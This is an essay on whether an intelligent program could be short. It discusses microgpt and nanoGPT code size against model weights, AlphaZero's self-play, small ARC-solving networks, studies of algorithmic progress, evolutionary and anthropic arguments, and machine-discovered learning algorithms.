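A trained language model consists of a program and a very large set of weights, which the program adjusted to fit the training text. Karpathy has spent years making the program shorter. His *minGPT* is about 300 lines long. *nanoGPT* uses about 300 lines to define the network and another 300 to train it, and can reproduce the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 in four days on one machine with eight processors.

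Both rely on PyTorch, a large library of standard routines. In February 2026, Karpathy's *microgpt* presented a program that trains and runs a small GPT (the type of model behind ChatGPT) in 200 lines of plain Python, without such a library. According to *The Illustrated MicroGPT*, he had previously got it down to 243 lines, before he found a simpler way to do backpropagation.

The program learns to invent names by reading a list of 32,033 real ones. For each letter, it does the following.

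1. It turns the letter and its position in the name into 16 numbers.
2. It uses attention to collect information from earlier letters. It calculates a "query" from the current letter and a "key" from each letter so far, and gives more weight to the letters whose keys match the query.
3. It passes the result through a small two-layer network and gives a probability to each of 27 possible next symbols (the 26 letters and a marker for the end of a name).
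4. It calculates its error, −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the symbol that really came next.

After each name, it calculates how a tiny change in each of its 4,192 weights would affect the average error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error.

Random guessing gives an error of ln 27 ≈ 3.30. After training on a thousand names, which takes about a minute on a laptop, the program has an error of about 2.37. It then typically gives the right symbol a probability of e^(−2.37), or 9%, compared with 4% at the start. It produces plausible names such as "karia" and "liole".

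The code is a tiny part of a large model. In the table below, a line of code takes 40 bytes, a weight 2 bytes and a token of text 4 bytes.

| Model | Code | Weights | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 8 kilobytes | 8 kilobytes | 0.2 megabytes |
| Smallest GPT-2, as nanoGPT trains it | 24 kilobytes, plus PyTorch | 250 megabytes | 36 gigabytes |
| Largest Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | – | 810 gigabytes | 60 terabytes |

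The largest Llama has about a hundred million times as many weights as microgpt, but their designs are similar. *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better* (Skarupke, 2026) describes the code of a modern open model as a stack of the same three components as the original 2017 Transformer.

Someone who had the code and the text wouldn't need the weights, because they could train the model again. Training involves random choices, but a computer generates these from a starting number called a seed. microgpt sets its seed to 42, so everyone who runs it gets the same result, as *How a GPT Works Line by Line* explains. Therefore

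K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(text) + K(seed) + c.

When thousands of processors train a large model, the order in which they add up numbers can vary, and rounding then produces slightly different totals. The program would also have to fix this order. Doing so would slow training but barely lengthen the program.

The formula shows that all of a model's learned content comes from a short program, a seed and the training text. This isn't the shortest description of a large model like Llama, because its training text is about 75 times larger than its weights. Storing Llama without the text takes at most 810 gigabytes, plus the code to run it. That is about a thousand times more than the human genome can hold, but 500 times less than the shortest list of the brain's wiring.

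### What 200 lines leave out

Karpathy says that microgpt, his 200-line program, contains the whole "algorithmic essence" of a GPT. Most of the additions he lists for turning it into a product make it faster. At the speed microgpt runs on his laptop, training the largest Llama would take roughly 400 billion years, and the trained model would take about three days to produce each token. So microgpt does not meet the requirement that an intelligent program answer in a usable time.

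Getting the speed back takes more code, but not an enormous amount. In 2024 Karpathy wrote about 5,000 lines that trained the largest GPT-2 on graphics processors in a day, without PyTorch. He then published nanochat, the inexpensive match for GPT-2 that Byrnes used to check his estimates. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, puts the complete chatbot, including its web page, at around 8,000 lines, or 320 kilobytes. Companies that train on thousands of processors for months need far more software to spread the work and recover from breakdowns.

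Post-training turns a model that has only learned to continue documents into a chatbot. Engineers first train the model further on carefully chosen conversations, using the same algorithm on new text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the model learns to produce more answers like those that scored well.

Reinforcement learning doesn't take much code, but the tasks and scoring programs might. If a company used 10,000 tasks, and each needed 200 lines of code to set up and score, the code would come to two million lines, or 80 megabytes. The scoring programs serve a similar purpose to the guiding signals in Byrnes's account of the brain, and they too might be much longer than the learner they guide. Byrnes also mentions that companies pay billions of dollars a year for training data written by human experts. This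 is a little like Lenat's project, except that the experts write examples for a learner instead of rules for a program.

Models also use tools, such as search engines and proof checkers. Counting these as part of the program would make it much longer, but people use the same tools, and we don't count them as part of the brain.

### Nielsen's prediction in late 2026

Nielsen doubted that anyone would write an intelligent program of a thousand lines or fewer. Today's models are far longer than that if their weights count as part of the program. But the weights are learned, and Nielsen's hope for a simple principle was about the program that learns them. A learning program of a few hundred lines can already turn text into a fluent model, and microgpt shows that little of this depends on code hidden in a library.

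Models have also become far more capable than any that existed when he wrote. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day, and it passed. Also on November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids, than the one OpenAI had released in September.

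Alpöge contributed a good deal to the Riemann proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began the search in a simpler setting, then steered it towards another where it might be possible to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. His attempt at a version people could read ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

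Byrnes had written that a proof of the hypothesis need not be intricate. The first proof is intricate, but somebody may find a much shorter one. A long proof also doesn't require a long program to find it. A program of a few thousand lines could, much like Levin search, try every possible text until a checker accepted one as a proof. It would be far too slow to use, so the achievement was to find a proof in a reasonable time.

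Such results show that a trained model can contribute to work that mathematicians had been unable to do for 167 years, but not that it matches the whole range of human abilities. The leading models are still stronger in some areas than others. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on a general index of capabilities in September 2026, and first in mathematics but not in software engineering. Learning an unfamiliar trade is harder to test. A released model can work from instructions and notes, but its weights normally stay fixed, so it doesn't build up skill over months as an apprentice does.

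Anthropic hasn't published the code that trains Claude, and nobody has shown that a thousand lines would be enough to produce such a model at a practical speed. Nielsen's prediction therefore hasn't been disproved, but it seems much less likely to be right than it did. He was also sceptical that an easily described neural network could ever be intelligent, and the Transformer is very easy to describe. nanochat is about fifty times shorter than the 16 megabytes within which he looked for the principles of human thought, although it is only about as capable as GPT-2.

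### Whether a simple learner borrows its complexity

Human brains wrote the text that language models learn from, so a simple learning algorithm might look intelligent only because it copies the output of something complex. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, describes models' capabilities as dependent on an enormous amount of data. He doubts that models have become much better in the last few years at learning from small amounts of data, and thinks that most of the improvement came from broader and better training text.

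This is a serious objection because text contains more than facts. A textbook that explains long division provides an algorithm, and a model that learns it gains a method of thinking that nobody wrote into the model's code. Millions of worked solutions, arguments and corrections might supply much of what people mean by reasoning. If brains needed a lot of innate structure to invent those methods, the shortest program that could become intelligent without human text might be much longer than a language model's code.

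Children also learn from other people. No child invents arithmetic, and a person who grew up without hearing any language would lack many ordinary abilities. So needing teachers shouldn't disqualify a learner from counting as intelligent. But children learn from thousands of times less text than language models do, and their distant ancestors developed language with nobody to copy it from.

Programs that learn without human examples are a better test of the objection. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning to imitate the moves of strong human players, using some 30 million positions from their games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. After playing against itself for three days, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, applied the method to chess as well. It needed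 about four hours of training, on some 5,000 specialised processors, to overtake Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time.

AlphaZero uses a neural network that looks at a position and estimates how good each move is and who will win. Before moving, the program uses these estimates to guide a search through about 800 possible continuations. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. After the game, the program adjusts the network to reduce

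(z − v)² − (π₁ ln p₁ + π₂ ln p₂ + …),

where v is the result the network predicted, z is the actual result, pᵢ is the probability it gave to move i, and πᵢ is the share of the search that went to that move. (The full formula also has a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large.) The network thus learns to guess immediately what the search took longer to find. With better guesses, the next search goes further, and the process repeats.

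This changes the calculation of where the learned content comes from. For AlphaZero,

K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(rules of chess) + K(seed) + c,

and there is no human text on the right-hand side. The network has more than 20 million weights, which take up about 40 megabytes. If the code and rules take 2,000 lines, or 80 kilobytes, they are a description of the weights that is 500 times shorter. The original training run also depended on accidents of timing between machines, but a slower version could avoid these and would presumably play just as well. AlphaZero's skill at chess is a good example of what Bennett called depth. It takes an enormous amount of computation to produce but very little information to describe.

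So superhuman ability doesn't always depend on borrowed complexity. But chess has exact rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, and no such simulator exists for raising a child or running a company. Mathematics is somewhere in between. A checker such as Lean can check a proof as reliably as the rules of chess determine who won, so a model can practise on problems that nobody has solved. There was no proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy, but it started from concepts that mathematicians had developed over centuries, and a mathematician guided it.

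### Very small networks and ARC puzzles

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC puzzles, which test whether a program can work out a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule such as "every shape falls to the bottom" turns the first grid into the second. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid. In one large test, people solved about 64% of the puzzles in a public set.

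*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes CompressARC, a network that starts each puzzle with no prior training. It searches for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids, counting the bits the network uses to generate them and the bits needed to correct its mistakes. A rule that applies to every grid takes fewer bits than a list of all the coloured squares, so this search tends to lead to the rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the network has only 76,000 weights and solves 20% of the puzzles in the original set, ARC-AGI-1.

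CompressARC uses no human text and can learn from as few as two examples, so it is one of the clearest cases in which learning quickly doesn't require a long program. But its creators describe the design as heavily engineered, with built-in assumptions that suit these puzzles, such as that a rule usually still works when colours are swapped. The human contribution takes few bits to specify, but choosing it required people who already knew what ARC puzzles look like.

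The Tiny Recursive Model does better with somewhat more help. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) started from an earlier system with 27 million weights and two networks running at different speeds, a design inspired by the brain. She replaced the two networks with a single two-layer network of 7 million weights, which made the system simpler and more accurate. The network makes a first attempt at the answer and then revises it up to 16 times, updating its working notes before each revision. It solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. These scores were higher than those of several large language models of the time that had over ten thousand times as many weights.

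Unlike CompressARC, this network trains in advance on many ARC puzzles, including the example pairs from the puzzles it will be tested on. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) notes that it also depends on heavy data augmentation, in which engineers create extra examples through changes such as rotating the grids and swapping colours. Both networks can only solve puzzles of this kind. They show that reasoning about unfamiliar patterns doesn't need billions of weights or vast amounts of human writing, but a program that could also hold a conversation might still need both.

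### A few ideas or many small ones

Even if a language model's code is short, it might be the result of thousands of small discoveries, each of which the shortest program would have to include. A widely cited estimate is that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to identify which changes were responsible.

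Researchers trained small Transformers, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes made a modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times, but the combined gain was smaller because some of the improvements overlap.

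That left most of the 22,000 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues then compared the two designs at different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation. They extended this trend to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023 and got the following gains.

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352-fold |
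| A better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| All the smaller improvements they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide up the credit is by their logarithms. The Transformer's share is

log 352 / log 3,360 ≈ 72%,

and the better balance brings the total for just two ideas to 88%.

The figure of 352 is an extrapolation from experiments in which the largest Transformer had 29 million weights. A typical notable model of 2023 used many thousands of times more computation, so a small error in the trend would change the figure a lot. The study also stops in 2023, and the total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 to be explained.

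In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes relies heavily on this study to estimate a tenfold gain since the Transformer. A commenter objected that the study tested only six of more than forty innovations, and listed many from recent Chinese models. One of the researchers replied that most of these came after the period they studied. Skarupke also thinks the small changes matter. The three components of a Transformer are still there, but engineers have changed almost every detail of them, and progress came from improvements "in a hundred different directions".

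Better text may have contributed more than either. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired training methods and text collections from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better text made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. They warn that their models were small and that their experiment couldn't detect the main value of newer methods, which is making very large training runs possible. If the result holds for larger models, it strengthens the objection about borrowed complexity, because much of the progress would have come from finding better human writing to learn from.

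Recent progress may have been much faster than any of these studies suggest. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025, once post-training is included. But developers who are catching up can train on the output of better models, so part of this gain comes from better data.

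This disagreement hardly affects the length of the program. If a modern model needs forty innovations beyond the original Transformer, and each takes 50 lines, they add 2,000 lines, or 80 kilobytes. The number of innovations matters more for how hard the program was to find. Byrnes cites a 2018 guess by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano thought twenty good graduate students from 1990 could plausibly have come close to the state of the art in three years if they had been given the computers, software tools and data of 2017, but none of its AI research. That would be 60 person-years of work, compared with the 2,000 that Lenat's team spent on Cyc.

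## Whether search can find intelligence without a designer who understands it

Christiano's figure of sixty person-years is based on people making the discoveries. A search could make some of them instead, by generating candidate designs, testing them and keeping the ones that do best. The people running it have to recognise success, but they don't have to know why a design succeeds. Allen and Greaves thought engineers would need a deep understanding of the mind before they could write the software. If search works, engineers might not need that understanding, and they could still find a design too complex for anyone to follow.

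How long a search takes depends largely on whether its tests reveal partial progress. A burglar may need a million attempts to open a safe with a six-digit code, but only sixty if each dial clicks at the right digit, even though the code is just as long.

### What evolution's success shows

Evolution had no foresight and no theory of the mind, yet it produced the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued from this that engineers can probably produce human-level AI before long. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of the argument. One is that a problem can't be extremely difficult if blind variation solved it, so engineers will probably solve it by some method of their own. The other is that engineers can run evolution again on fast enough computers.

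Both versions assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, but its success on Earth doesn't show this. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who wonders about the matter will find that it evolved on their planet, because the other planets have nobody to notice the failure. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

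How much it weakens the argument depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a thought experiment in which ten people will exist if a fair coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random choice from everyone who exists. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. After tails, only 1% of people are. So

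P(heads) = 1 / (1 + 0.01) = 100/101 ≈ 99%.

If you apply the same rule to evolution and consider only human-level thinkers, its success on Earth is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve. All such thinkers would find that evolution had succeeded, whether success was likely or almost impossible.

The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more people like you exist. This makes tails 100 times more likely than heads before you see your room number, which exactly cancels the other effect and brings the chance of heads back to 50%. Applied to evolution, the assumption makes it about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely that intelligence evolves easily than that its evolution is nearly impossible, and no biological evidence could outweigh that. Many people find this hard to accept, especially because the same assumption would make you certain that infinitely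 many people like you exist if you had started with any probability above zero that they do.

The selection effect is a problem for anyone who hopes to repeat evolution's search, but not for the upper limit that the genome sets on the brain's innate design. The brain's design exists and fits in 750 megabytes however lucky evolution was. Luck can also be expressed in bits. A one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance is like correctly guessing

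log₂ 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3,322

coin tosses in a row, which is about as much information as ten lines of code. Those ten lines would make almost no difference to the length of the program, but they could put it beyond the reach of any blind search.

### Clever animals and hard steps

Some evidence isn't subject to the selection effect. We could have evolved to ask these questions whether or not echolocation existed, so finding it on Earth is a fair sign that it isn't very hard to evolve. The same is true of intelligence outside our own line of descent. Elephants, crows and octopuses all became clever separately from us, and our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from a primitive nervous system to memory, complex learning and tool use probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

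This evidence is weaker for the steps before that ancestor and for the steps from crow-level to human-level intelligence. The ancestor already had neurons, and if those evolved by a fluke, every clever animal inherited the result. It may also have had some obscure piece of biochemistry that made large brains possible later. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use a family of light-sensitive proteins that those lineages inherited. Birds may think with circuits that can't be extended to human abilities, just as a chess program can't be extended to hold a conversation.

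No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. This might mean that the last stage is very hard to evolve, but it might also mean that the first species to reach it stops others from following. Humans have taken the role of dominant tool user, and all other hominins are extinct.

The timing of evolution provides some evidence about the last stretch. The economist Robin Hanson imagined someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Most attempts fail, but in the rare ones that succeed, the three hardest locks take about equally long, because anyone who spent ten hours on one of them ran out of time. The time left at the end also tends to be about as long as the time spent on a hard lock.

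Suppose, similarly, that intelligence requires n steps in order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in total and has 1.1 billion left, the share of successful planets that succeed at least as early as Earth did is

(4.4 / 5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ.

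For seven steps, this probability is 21%, so Earth would be a little early but not unusually so. For a hundred steps, it is one in five billion. Earth's history therefore probably contains only a handful of such steps. They would typically be hundreds of millions of years apart, so it's unlikely that more than one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

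The timing is also some evidence against intelligence evolving easily. The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that if evolution usually needed far less than four billion years to produce intelligence, it's odd that it took so long on Earth. The model can also miss some kinds of bad luck. If most planets quickly evolve a type of nervous system that can never lead to human intelligence, and that type crowds out better ones, the timing would still look normal on the few planets where intelligence did evolve.

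### How much computation evolution used

Even if evolution needed no special luck, repeating it could take an impractical amount of computing. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much by adding up what every animal's nervous system has ever done. (TAI is transformative AI.) Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the calculation. Neurons appeared about a billion years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. About 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, and the average ancestor's nervous system did as much as a nematode worm's, some 10⁴ arithmetic operations a second. The total is

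10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ operations.

Cotra estimated that animal nervous systems performed about 10⁴¹ operations over the course of evolution. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about three million billion years to do as many. Cotra treated the estimate as a soft upper bound on the computation needed to train transformative AI, and gave it a weight of only 10% among six estimates.

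Shulman and Bostrom's approach gives a higher total. They allow for 10²⁵ neurons alive at once, about a tenth of them in insects. Even a very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second, so simulating them all for a billion years would take about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations. With more abstract or more detailed models, their range runs from roughly 10³⁸ to 10⁵¹.

These totals may far exceed what engineers would need, because very little of evolution was selection for intelligence. By Shulman and Bostrom's figures, humans before farming had less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons. Natural selection also acted on immune systems, digestion and escape from predators, and mutations that had already proved fatal countless times kept recurring. Each test also yields little information, since an animal that dies young leaves no record of which gene was at fault, whereas backpropagation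 corrects every connection in a neural network at once.

Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they see no good way to narrow this down. Using Cotra's figure, the supercomputer would still need about 30 billion years if the saving were 5 orders of magnitude, but only a hundredth of a second if it were 25.

The estimate could also be too low, because it counts only neurons and leaves out the animals' environment. Ahuja and Schmidt collected attempts to correct this, and the results differ greatly. One critic adds less than 10³⁰ operations for simulating an environment, which hardly changes the total. Another would simulate the Earth's molecules, which would take 10⁶⁰ operations. A third, the forecaster Ege Erdil, calculated an upper limit of 10⁴⁵ from the energy the Earth has received from the Sun and the least energy a computation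 can use. Ahuja and Schmidt lowered this limit to 2 × 10⁴⁰ by assuming that computation is only as efficient as an animal's body. Erdil would also multiply Cotra's figure by up to a million to allow for the selection effect.

The simulated world might not need much detail, since AlphaZero needed only a chessboard to learn chess. But nobody knows how detailed a world must be for a search in it to produce something that can also run a shop.

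### Evolving a learning algorithm from nothing

Researchers have run much smaller searches for the learning algorithm itself. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) started with empty programs and 65 basic operations, such as adding numbers or multiplying a list by a number. The operations included no calculus and nothing specific to machine learning. Each program had three parts, which set up its memory, made a prediction and learned from the right answer.

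The search keeps a population of programs on each processor. In every cycle it picks ten at random, copies the one that scored best, changes the copy slightly and deletes the oldest program. A change might insert or remove an instruction, alter one of its inputs, or rewrite a whole part at random. The largest experiments ran on 10,000 processors for five days. At 2,000 programs a second on each processor, the low end of the speeds Real and colleagues report, an experiment of that size would test about nine trillion programs.

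Good programs are rare. On the task of fitting a straight-line relationship, only one random program in ten million did better than the standard method, even though Real and colleagues had limited the search to the necessary operations and fixed the program's length. On another simple task, the figure was about one in 10¹². Evolution was five times more efficient than random search on the easiest task, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

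They then generated data with small two-layer neural networks and searched for programs that could predict the networks' outputs. When a program had to match only one network, the search evolved one with that network's connection strengths written into it. When a program had to match up to a hundred different networks, fixed strengths were no longer enough, and the search evolved a 14-instruction program that learned them by backpropagation. Even at only ten bits per instruction, there are about 10⁴² programs of that length, so the search could have tried only a tiny fraction of them. It found this one because partly correct programs scored better than useless ones. The experiment also shows how a varied environment can favour programs that learn over programs that store answers.

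Real and colleagues ran a freer search that allowed all 65 operations and programs of any length. Each program had to tell two categories of small photographs apart. They compared the best evolved program with two standard methods, which they tuned using the same total amount of computing.

| Test images | Evolved program | Two-layer neural network | Linear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs like those in the search | 84.1% | 82.2% | 77.7% |
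| House numbers | 88.1% | 85.1% | 59.6% |
| A larger photograph collection, shrunk | 80.8% | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| Clothes | 98.6% | 98.2% | 97.9% |

The program had rediscovered several techniques that researchers already used, such as adding noise to the input and combining the weights from different stages of training. It was still much weaker than the best image-recognition methods of the time. The search could not have found those methods because its programs process one example at a time and have no loops, so they cannot represent convolution. People also chose the tasks, the scoring and the division into three parts, and they adjusted some of the evolved code by hand before testing it on full-sized images. The learning algorithm itself, however, came from the search.

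### Learning rules that machines discovered

Oh et al. (2025, *Nature*) at Google DeepMind searched for a better reinforcement learning rule. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person writes the formula that determines how an agent (the program that acts) changes after a reward. They replaced this formula with a second neural network, which receives the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and produces targets towards which the agent adjusts itself.

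The rule network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. Many agents, each in its own game, learn from it at the same time. The system then calculates how a small change in the rule network would have affected the agents' later rewards, and adjusts the network to increase them. The agents also make some predictions whose meaning the researchers did not specify. By the end of training, these predictions carried information about large upcoming rewards and about how uncertain the agent's future choices would be.

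The researchers trained one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, then fixed the rule and used it to train new agents. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports an average of 13.86 over the middle half of the scores, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. This was higher than any earlier hand-designed rule had scored. Disco57 also did well in kinds of games it had not been trained on, and a second version, trained on 103 games, did better still.

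People still supplied the games, the scoring, the agents' networks and the method for adjusting the rule. The search also took a lot of computation. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that the 103-game version took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores, and that the 57-game version had needed about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best form.

Gaspard also tested the 103-game rule on six small tasks, with much simpler agents and shorter training than DeepMind used. The rule beat DQN, a hand-designed rule from 2015, on only two. These conditions were unfavourable to it, but the result suggests that the best rule at one scale can be ordinary at another.

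Gaspard's own experiment replaced the human-designed games with random neural networks that determine what happens after each move. The discovered rule beat an untrained one on all 26 test games but lost to DQN on the six that people had designed. So a search can learn something useful without human-designed games, although Gaspard carefully designed the family of random games and kept only those that a close relative of DQN could learn. The experiment was a single run on a small budget, and nobody knows how much better a longer one would do.

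In some searches, language models now propose the changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite code and an automatic test to select the best versions. In *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, it found new algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. The standard method for these games plays against itself many times and records its "regret" for each alternative choice, which is how much better it would have done by making that choice. It then makes the choices with the most regret more often. AlphaEvolve found a variant that adjusts how quickly old regrets fade based on how unstable the regrets are, and it beat the best existing methods. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses language models to evolve reinforcement learning algorithms.

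In this kind of search, the changes are suggested by a language model trained on thousands of papers about learning algorithms, so they are much more likely to work than random changes to code. The results are good evidence that machines can help to improve learning algorithms, but weaker evidence that a search could have found them without what people already knew.

### Whether search favours simple designs

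If random variation tends to produce simple things, a search might find a simple intelligent program if one exists. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, found this tendency in a simulation of square tiles that stick together, much as proteins assemble into clusters. Each genome describes up to 16 kinds of tile and which edges attract each other. The simulation gave every shape made of 16 tiles the same maximum fitness. Of the 13,079,255 such shapes, only 17 look the same after a quarter turn, but those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that evolved.

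Selection can't explain this, because all the shapes were equally fit. A symmetric shape uses the same few tiles repeatedly, so only a small part of the genome has to be right and the rest can be almost anything. Many more genomes therefore produce it. In general, if K is the approximate complexity of a form, the probability P that a random genome produces it satisfies

P ≤ 2^(−aK − b),

where a and b depend on the system. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the limit by a constant factor, much as each extra bit halves a program's weight in Solomonoff's method.

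Johnston and colleagues found a similar pattern in nature. RNA molecules 30 letters long have about three million possible folding patterns, but a database of natural RNA contains only 17,603 of them, and these tend to be simple. They also randomly varied 156 chemical quantities in a model of how yeast cells divide. The rhythm of real yeast was both the simplest and the most common they found.

It is less clear that this applies to brains. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias in biomorphs, branching figures that Richard Dawkins invented as a model of development, but says that clear evidence from real embryos will be harder to get. Johnston and colleagues say that the bias may be weak for traits that depend on many genes. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), they add that complex and asymmetric structures are common in living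 things, often because such structures work better. They consider it an open question whether brains show the bias. They expect early forms to be simpler than later ones, because evolution needs time to find the rarer, more complicated designs.

That fits both the repetition in the cortex and the brain's many special cases. A mutation that produces more of the same tissue is a simple change, so it should turn up often. Selection can then add refinements for the reasons Kokotajlo gave. If the bias extends to brains, evolution would probably have produced simple designs early, so an intricate brain is slightly stronger evidence that simple designs fail than Kokotajlo's argument suggests.

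But the bias applies to the form that a genome produces, not to the genome itself, so a search can find a simple method encoded in a complicated way. The genomes that produce a simple shape include long ones full of instructions that do nothing. Real and colleagues' evolved programs also contained redundant instructions. The researchers had to remove these and rearrange others before they could explain how the best program worked.

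### Length and the cost of finding a program

For a search, the length of a program matters less than how often partial success shows up in the tests. Suppose that a program has l bits and that the search can tell whether each block of b bits is right before it moves on to the next. It then needs at most about

(l / b) × 2ᵇ

tries. A million-bit program with a test after every ten bits takes about 100 million tries. A 100-bit program that does nothing until every bit is right can take 10³⁰, which is why Levin search is so slow. Real problems rarely divide so neatly, but the hard steps in Hanson's model are similar to long blocks without a test.

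The same contrast appears in real searches. The largest Llama 3 model has 810 gigabytes of weights, and training found them in about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, because a slightly better set of weights makes slightly better predictions. A common type of encryption key is only 16 bytes long, but a nearly correct key decrypts nothing, so a search has to try the 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys one by one. Trying them all would take about ten trillion times as many operations as training Llama did, even at one operation per key.

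An engineer who relies on search therefore has a reason to choose long designs. Hand-designed learning rules fit in a few equations, but Oh and colleagues used a neural network for theirs because a network is flexible and they could improve it by small adjustments. The first program to match human abilities might be enormous for the same reason, even if a much shorter one exists.

People can overlook short programs for a long time. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for better ways to sort very short lists, which computers do constantly as part of sorting longer ones. For lists of three items, the best routine people had written took 18 instructions, and the search found one that takes 17.
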